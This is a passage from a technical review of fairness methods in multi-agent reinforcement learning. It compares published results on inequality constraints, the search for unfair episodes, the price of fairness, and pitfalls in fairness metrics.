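| FEN | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.04 | 10.90 |
| FEN with ELD | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 7.43 |
| SOTO, Gini | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.71 | 22.87 |
| SOTO with ELD | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.44 | 17.90 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| WQMIX with ELD | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 9.08 |

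For COMA, FEN and SOTO, the MRE fell by 22–41%. The coefficient of variation, which ELD does not train on, also fell, so the improvement does not depend on flaws in the new measure. But even in the best of these cases, the agents were far from equal, with one using the resource 52% of the time and another 5%. With SOTO, the worst-off agent still got almost nothing.

WQMIX had the lowest inequality in the table because its agents hardly used the resource. Agents acting at random had a similar CV (0.26) and used it 16% of the time.

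The effect of ELD on WQMIX is harder to explain. Utilization rose from 35% to 78%, but the MRE rose from 0.05 to 9.08. A constraint on inequality should not make a nearly equal team much less equal. According to the paper, ELD behaves like the original algorithm when the team is within its budget, so WQMIX should have changed little. Nguyen and colleagues view the result as a move to more productive behaviour, but the constraint does not directly explain that move.

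They tuned the tolerance and the budget on separate validation runs but do not report the values, so it is unclear whether any of these teams met the constraint. The table shows only that inequality fell in three of four cases.

The paper does usefully test the multiplier's cap, trying values from 2 to 20 with SOTO in the Matthew effect game. The MRE stayed high at low caps, and improvements levelled off at caps of about 12 to 15, while the team's return changed little. *AdaFair-MARL* has no such test, though its multiplier stayed at its cap in the strictest setting.

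### Searching for unfair episodes

A team can also meet a constraint on the average even when some episodes are very uneven. For example, a team of three averages 0.75 if its Jain's index is 1 in 60% of episodes and 0.375, close to the minimum, in the rest.

*FairTest*, published in September 2026, looks for such episodes after training. It counts an episode as a failure if Jain's index of the agents' rewards is at or below a threshold. The search starts from episodes produced by the trained policy and keeps those that seem most likely to lead to failures. It then changes the agents' positions and speeds partway through an episode and lets the policy continue from there. It also splices together parts of different episodes and runs the resulting candidates after the search to check them.

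In the experiments, teams of three agents navigated to landmarks, foraged for food or pursued prey. The teams learned with QMIX or with IQL, in which each agent learns independently. The table gives the average number of failures over ten test runs. The threshold was 0.80 for navigation and pursuit and 0.67 for foraging, the level at which one agent gets nothing and the other two share equally.

| Task | Algorithm | Random testing | FairTest |
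|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | IQL | 84 | 1,127 |
| Navigation | QMIX | 96 | 1,055 |
| Foraging | IQL | 4,702 | 20,592 |
| Foraging | QMIX | 4,707 | 19,403 |
| Pursuit | IQL | 883 | 4,523 |
| Pursuit | QMIX | 433 | 1,931 |

The search found 4 to 13 times as many failures as random testing. On navigation, random testing found failures in only about 0.5% of its 18,000 episodes, so a designer who checked a few dozen would probably have missed the problem.

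The comparison may not be equal, however. Every method had a stated budget of 18,000 episodes, but FairTest reports more than 18,000 failures in foraging. It also runs 7,500 candidate episodes at the start of each of its three rounds, or 22,500 in total. The budget therefore seems to leave out some of the episodes FairTest uses, so FairTest's advantage per episode is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

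The failures also don't measure how often unfairness would occur in use. The search is designed to create unusual situations, and some make equal rewards difficult for any policy. A predator that starts far from the prey gets a lower reward than its teammates even if it takes the best route. In foraging, the agents have different abilities, and some food requires more ability than a weaker agent has. To attribute a failure to the policy, a tester would need to know how fair the best policy could be from the same starting point.

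None of the tested teams had trained under a fairness constraint, so the experiments show that ordinary policies can fail in this way but not whether a multiplier would prevent it. Running the same search on teams trained with *AdaFair-MARL* or ELD would test this. A designer who wants fairness in nearly every episode can also constrain the share of unfair episodes instead of the average index. Chen and colleagues mention a similar multiplier method that limits the probability of a safety violation.

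## What fairness costs the team, and when it helps

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, introduced a standard measure of what fairness costs. They compare two ways of allocating resources: the one with the highest total benefit and one that meets some definition of fairness. The price of fairness is the relative loss:

price = (highest total − total of the fair solution) / highest total

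Suppose three robots can deliver either 6, 4 and 2 boxes or 3, 3 and 3. Choosing equal shares reduces the team's total from 12 boxes to 9, a loss of 25%. If they can also deliver 4, 4 and 4, they can share the work equally without reducing the total.

By this definition the price of fairness can't be negative, because no solution beats the highest total. Yet in several experiments a fairness term raised output. This can happen because researchers rarely know the highest total, so they compare the fair team with another trained team. If the fair team produces more, the other team either failed to find the best policy or was trained for a different goal, such as maximizing each agent's own reward. The measured price therefore reflects both the output a team must give up to be fair and the fairness term's effect on learning.

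### What the designer counts

Consider two agents that work in parallel on 12 sub-tasks. One needs 1 minute per sub-task and the other needs 3.

| Sub-tasks | Minutes worked | Team finishes after | Gini of sub-tasks | Gini of minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3 | 9, 9 | 9 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8, 4 | 8, 12 | 12 minutes | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 7, 5 | 7, 15 | 15 minutes | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 6, 6 | 6, 18 | 18 minutes | 0 | 0.25 |

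The 9–3 split is the fastest and gives the agents equal working time, so equalising working time doesn't reduce the team's output. Giving the agents equal numbers of sub-tasks doubles the time, which cuts output per minute by 50%. A Gini penalty on sub-tasks pushes the team towards this slower split, while the same penalty on minutes worked pushes it towards the 9–3 split.

Giving both agents the same number of sub-tasks reduces team performance more when their skills differ more. If the slower agent takes k times as long per sub-task, the loss is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 20% for k = 1.5 and 33% for k = 2. A designer may still accept this loss if each sub-task is equally tiring, since the 9–3 split gives the faster agent three times the burden.

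Here, the agents can work for equal time without slowing the team only because they work in parallel. If they had to take turns at a single workstation, the faster agent could finish all the tasks alone in 12 minutes, while the 9–3 split would take 18 minutes and the 6–6 split 24. Equal working time would then reduce the number of tasks completed per minute by 33%.

### When agents need different roles

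Even identical agents may do better with an uneven division if the task requires different roles. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader that steers away from them. The reward was 50 for a capture and −0.1 for each step without one. The evader always moved at a speed of 1.0, while the pursuers' speed fell over 125,000 training episodes from 1.2, at which one pursuer can catch the evader alone, to 0.4, at which they have to cooperate. Each test covered 100 episodes and five training runs.

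Pursuers rewarded only for their own captures did poorly once they were no faster than the evader. Pursuers with a shared reward still did well at half the evader's speed, but one of them made most of the captures while the other two herded the evader towards it.

Grupen and colleagues call a team fair if an agent's identity does not predict its contribution to the reward (here, its captures). To enforce this, they gave all three pursuers identical neural networks, so that swapping two pursuers' positions also swaps their actions. They prove that this makes the team exactly fair if the pursuers are equally capable and equally likely to start in each position. In a softer version, the networks can differ, but a penalty with weight λ discourages pursuers from choosing different headings in the same situation.

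With the softer version, fairness reduced the success rate little or not at all down to a pursuer speed of 0.8. At lower speeds, the success rate fell quickly when λ was high. Values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5 preserved success down to a speed of 0.7, but made the teams slightly less fair. Teams with identical networks began to fail at speeds just below 0.9. Grupen and colleagues conclude that fairness does not hurt the performance of skilled teams but hurts it more as skill decreases, because slow pursuers can succeed only by taking fixed roles.

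However, this loss in performance comes from the method, not from fairness as the paper defines it. A team could keep its unequal roles and assign them by lot before each episode. Because the pursuers are identical, the success rate would not change, and each would make a third of the captures in the long run. Fairness therefore need not lower the success rate at any speed, provided that the pursuers can coordinate the draw. If they differed in skill, drawing lots would sometimes put a pursuer in the wrong role, and the success rate would fall.

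### When a resource has to change hands

Taking turns reduces the team's output if each handover takes time. Suppose two agents share a machine for 100 steps and every handover wastes one step. If one agent keeps the machine throughout, the team gets 100 productive steps. A single handover halfway through leaves 99, a loss of 1%. If the agents switch after every five productive steps, they lose one step in six, or about 17%.

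How much team performance falls depends on how soon the agents' shares have to even out. A Gini penalty at the end of the episode lets each agent take one long turn, whereas a penalty at every step favours frequent switching. In job scheduling, Jiang and Lu's Fair-Efficient Network (FEN) lowered resource use by six percentage points but made shares far more equal.

Redistributing income can hurt performance in a different way, by weakening the incentive to work. In the simulated economy of Zheng and colleagues, the trained tax policy lowered productivity by 11%.

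### When the slowest member sets the pace

A fairer division of work can speed up a team that isn't finished until its last member is. For example, two drones hover 1 km and 3 km east of a landing pad, and a second pad lies 2 km west of the first. If the nearer drone takes the nearer pad, the drones fly 1 km and 5 km. If they swap pads, each flies 3 km. The total is 6 km either way, but the second plan is even and the last drone lands sooner.

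Aloor and colleagues trained agents to choose goals in a similar setting, with three agents, three goals and three obstacles. At each training step, the program assigned each agent a goal and rewarded the agent for being close to it. One version chose the assignment with the least total distance. A "min-max" version minimized the longest distance any agent had to cover. A third combined the min-max assignment with a fairness reward that rose as the distances travelled became more even. In testing, the agents had to choose goals themselves.

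The table shows medians over 100 test episodes. The coefficients of variation (CV) are the inverses of the published fairness scores.

| Agents | CV, least total | CV, min-max | CV, min-max + reward | Distance, least total | Distance, min-max | Distance, min-max + reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 4.08 | 4.06 | 4.04 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 5.47 | 5.81 | 5.60 |
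| 7 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 7.40 | 7.64 | 8.12 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 10.04 | 10.58 | 11.68 |

Compared with least-total training, the full method improved the fairness score by 21% and increased the total distance by 7% on average. The change in distance ranged from −1% with three agents to +16% with ten. The teams did not take longer to finish, however. With seven agents, the time until everyone had reached a goal fell from 59% of the episode to 53%.

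Most of the gain in fairness came from the min-max assignment, not from the fairness term in the reward. The assignment alone improved the fairness score by about 17% and increased the distance by 4%. With ten agents, adding the fairness reward increased the distance by another 10% without making the division more even.

Aloor and colleagues observed that some of the extra distance came from agents loitering in crowded environments to improve the fairness score. An agent with a short trip can even out the distances by travelling further than it needs to. Any penalty on the spread of a cost creates this incentive, but minimizing the largest cost does not, because extra travel by the other agents can't reduce the largest cost.

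The effect on distance also varied widely between tasks. The full method was fairer than least-total training and shortened the distance by 16% when three agents arranged themselves in a circle. With five agents forming a line, the full method lengthened the distance from 6.12 to 8.06, and the min-max assignment alone lengthened it to 13.16. The average of 7% is a poor guide to other tasks.

In Jiang and Lu's manufacturing plant task, every product needs a part from each agent, so output depends even more directly on the slowest member. Agents trained with FEN made more than twice as many products as selfish agents.

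### When early advantages compound

Sharing opportunities can also raise output when success makes an agent more capable, but only if the benefits eventually level off. Suppose two agents each deliver 1 box per minute, and a designer has four upgrades to distribute.

| Effect of an upgrade | All four to one agent | Two to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 box per minute, up to a speed of 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
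| Adds 1 box per minute, no limit | 5 + 1 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Doubles the agent's speed, no limit | 16 + 1 = 17 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

In Jiang and Lu's ghost-eating game, FEN had a slightly higher total than selfish agents. The game resembles the first row because growth has a limit. If agents kept growing faster the more they ate, the team would do best to let the leader eat most of the ghosts, and sharing them equally would give a much lower total.

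A fairness term may also help agents learn by giving all of them practice, since an agent that rarely gets a chance to act has little opportunity to improve. This might explain why some of *AdaFair-MARL*'s constrained hospital teams succeeded more often than the team trained without a constraint.

### When free-riding ruins a common resource

In Harvest, apples regrow more slowly when agents take too many. Hughes and colleagues found that envious agents reduced this overharvesting, but they compared them with selfish agents, which were not trained to maximize the group's total.

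*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* uses a more demanding baseline, in which all agents learn from their combined reward. To compute the learning signal, its fair versions divide each agent's advantage by the agent's expected return raised to the power α, so gains for agents with low returns count more.

The agents update their policies one at a time in random order, and each update accounts for the earlier ones. In theory, this never lowers the fairness objective, and learning approaches policies that no agent can improve on by changing its own behaviour alone. The team may still get stuck in a poor arrangement that several agents would have to change together.

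In Harvest, the fair versions collected slightly more apples than the baselines and divided them more equally. In Cleanup, they were again fairer but collected barely more apples than the baselines. The proportional-fairness method of Xu and colleagues appeared to do better in Cleanup, and in Harvest it matched the stronger of the two new algorithms on both apples collected and equality.

These small differences are hard to interpret. The shaded bands on the paper's learning curves show the highest and lowest values within a moving window of 100 points, so they don't measure how much separate training runs differ. The algorithms also used different settings. For example, in Harvest the policy learning rate was 0.0003 for one baseline and 0.0005 for two of its three fair counterparts.

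Xu and colleagues had found a much larger benefit in their version of Cleanup, where teams trained on proportional fairness collected about three times as many apples as teams trained on the plain sum. One possible reason is that a fairness objective helps most when the baseline algorithm learns poorly. But the two studies also used different game settings, including episode lengths of 100 and 500 steps, so their results don't establish whether this explanation is right.

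Performance often got worse when aversion to inequality was strong (α above 1), because the objective then depended mostly on the agents with the lowest returns. If those agents explored badly, the learning signal became unstable for the whole team.

### When there is enough work for everyone

A team may share work reasonably evenly without a fairness term. *Beyond Task Performance* simulated a team clearing floating plastic from a harbour, with two fast scouts that see far and two slower foragers that remove any waste they reach. The study compared three methods over 100 episodes of up to 150 steps: learned policies, greedy agents that always took the action with the highest immediate reward, and a method in which scouts wandered in random patterns called Lévy walks while foragers went to the nearest known waste.

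The Gini coefficient of the two foragers' work started between 0.2 and 0.3 for all three methods, out of a maximum of 0.5. It hardly changed for the Lévy walks but clearly fell for the learned and greedy teams, even though the greedy agents ignored their teammates.

The study attributes the difference to how quickly the scouts found waste. The learned and greedy scouts kept finding more than one forager could clear, while scouts using Lévy walks found small batches, which the nearer forager tended to clear before the other arrived. The more productive teams were also fairer because fast scouting increased both output and fairness, not because fairness raised output.

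The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed one forager.

| Method | Waste collected, two foragers | Waste collected, one forager |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policies | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Greedy | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Lévy walks | 80.4% | 78.6% |

In the learned and greedy teams, one forager alone could collect nearly everything within the time limit. The second forager did much of the work but added nothing to the final amount, although it may have helped the team finish sooner. An even division of work therefore doesn't show that a team needs all its members.

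A Gini penalty should reduce team performance only slightly when sub-tasks are plentiful, because each agent can find one close by. When they are scarce, keeping agents' sub-task counts equal may require a distant agent to travel to a sub-task that a teammate could reach at once.

### When everyone earns less

A fairness term can also narrow the gap between agents by making all of them worse off. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fair-PPO, which adds a penalty to the PPO algorithm for gaps between two groups rather than between individuals. One part of the penalty, with weight α, measures the gap in the groups' average rewards over the last episode. The other, with weight β, measures the gap in the rewards the groups can expect from the current state onwards.

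*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a preprint, includes a test that aims to equalize the rewards of slow and fast agents in a berry-growing game. Half the agents can move only every second turn. The preprint lists the four combinations of weights that left the smallest gaps, with the change in rewards relative to ordinary PPO.

| Remaining gap | Slow agents | Fast agents | α | β |
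|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | −53% | −56% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.26 | −50% | −52% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.29 | −47% | −47% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.29 | −44% | −45% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The penalty is supposed to help the slow agents, but they lost about half their rewards. The gap between fast and slow agents shrank by up to 50–60%, which the preprint emphasizes, but this gap is an absolute difference, so halving everyone's rewards would also halve it. With both weights at 1, fast and slow agents each lost 47%. The slow agents still earned the same fraction of what the fast agents earned, so the smaller gap reflects lower rewards, not a more equal division. With the fairest setting, that fraction rose by only about 7%, for example from 60% to 64%.

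The preprint also tested counterfactual fairness, which compares a game where all agents are fast with one where all are slow. Two of the four fairest settings raised rewards for both groups, in one case by 5% and 18%, while the other two lowered them by 33–42%. The remaining gaps were larger in the settings that raised rewards.

La Malfa and colleagues also compared Fair-PPO with FEN and with SOTO, the two-policy method of Zimmer and colleagues. In the berry game, FEN had the smallest gap between slow and fast agents, but the highest inequality among individuals and the lowest rewards. Its agents learned to eat berries until none were left. Fair-PPO and SOTO offered similar trade-offs between fairness and reward.

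### A price that may not be one

The second test simulates a hospital that admits 300 patients a day. Three learning agents send patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors where they are needed. Fairness here concerns the gap in rewards between patients with and without impaired mobility, not differences among the three agents.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between patient groups |
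|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.69 | 5.31 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.84 | 6.62 |
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 |

The fairest setting treated 35% fewer patients than PPO and had a 22% smaller gap. But PPO is a weak benchmark. It sent only 6% of patients to the most suitable ward and more than half to a wrong one, and SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as PPO did. The fairest setting treated 71% fewer patients than SOTO, and even that figure may understate the loss if a better policy exists.

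Another table in the same paper also casts doubt on the 35% figure. It reports results for a different definition of fairness, which should not affect PPO because PPO has no fairness penalty. Yet PPO treats only 63.85 patients a day in this table, compared with 105.92 in the first, while SOTO and FEN hardly change. La Malfa and colleagues don't explain the difference. If ordinary PPO sometimes treats 64 patients and sometimes 106, then a Fair-PPO team that treats 69 may have lost nothing to the penalty.

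### How a team can look fair by doing little

Low output affects fairness measures in different ways. In the table below, the gap is the difference between the busiest and least busy of three robots.

| Boxes per robot | Total | Gap | Gini | Fewest boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 | 12 | 4 | 0.222 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 2 | 0.222 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

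Halving every robot's output halves the gap between robots but leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, so a relative measure shows that the division is no fairer. But the Gini coefficient is the same whether each robot delivers one box or four. Agents that do little may also get similar, small amounts, as WQMIX's agents did in job scheduling.

The measure that Grupen and colleagues use has a related weakness. It is the mutual information between identity and reward, or how much knowing a pursuer's identity helps to predict its reward. Suppose one of three pursuers makes every capture. The mutual information between a pursuer's identity and whether it made a capture is then 0.92 bits if the team always succeeds, 0.32 bits if it succeeds half the time, and 0.05 bits if it succeeds in one episode out of ten. The score falls as if the team had become fairer, even though the same pursuer still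 makes every capture. Grupen and colleagues acknowledge that low scores at low speeds are partly an artefact of this kind.

Calculating the measure only for successful episodes would remove the problem in this example, because the value would stay at 0.92 bits. A study that does this also needs to report the success rate, since a team that succeeds only in easy situations may share work more evenly in those situations.

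Incomplete work can also distort comparisons of efficiency. In Aloor and colleagues' test with three agents, FEN's total distance was only 1.52, compared with 4.04 for their own method, but its success rate was 10%, against 99.7%. With ten agents, a team trained on randomly assigned goals had a slightly better fairness score than the full method, but only 79% of its agents reached a goal, compared with 96%.

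A study can rule out most of these errors by reporting the team's output without the fairness term, alongside the output of the most productive team available. It should also report the amount for each agent, or at least for the worst-off one. If that agent received less than it did without the fairness term, as the slow berry-growers did, it did not benefit from the smaller gap. When the amounts measure a burden, such as chest compressions, the staff may welcome less work for everyone, so the success rate is needed to check whether patients still got their treatment.

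Readers also need to know how many episodes ended with no work done and what fairness value the program gave those episodes. If it counts idle teams as perfectly fair, a high average fairness may come from episodes in which no one worked. Results for agents that act at random are a useful baseline, because a trained team that is equally fair and hardly more productive has learned little about sharing work.

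Results from a single fair team give only one point on the trade-off between fairness and output. Training the team several times at each of several penalty weights would show whether it could have been just as fair with a higher output.
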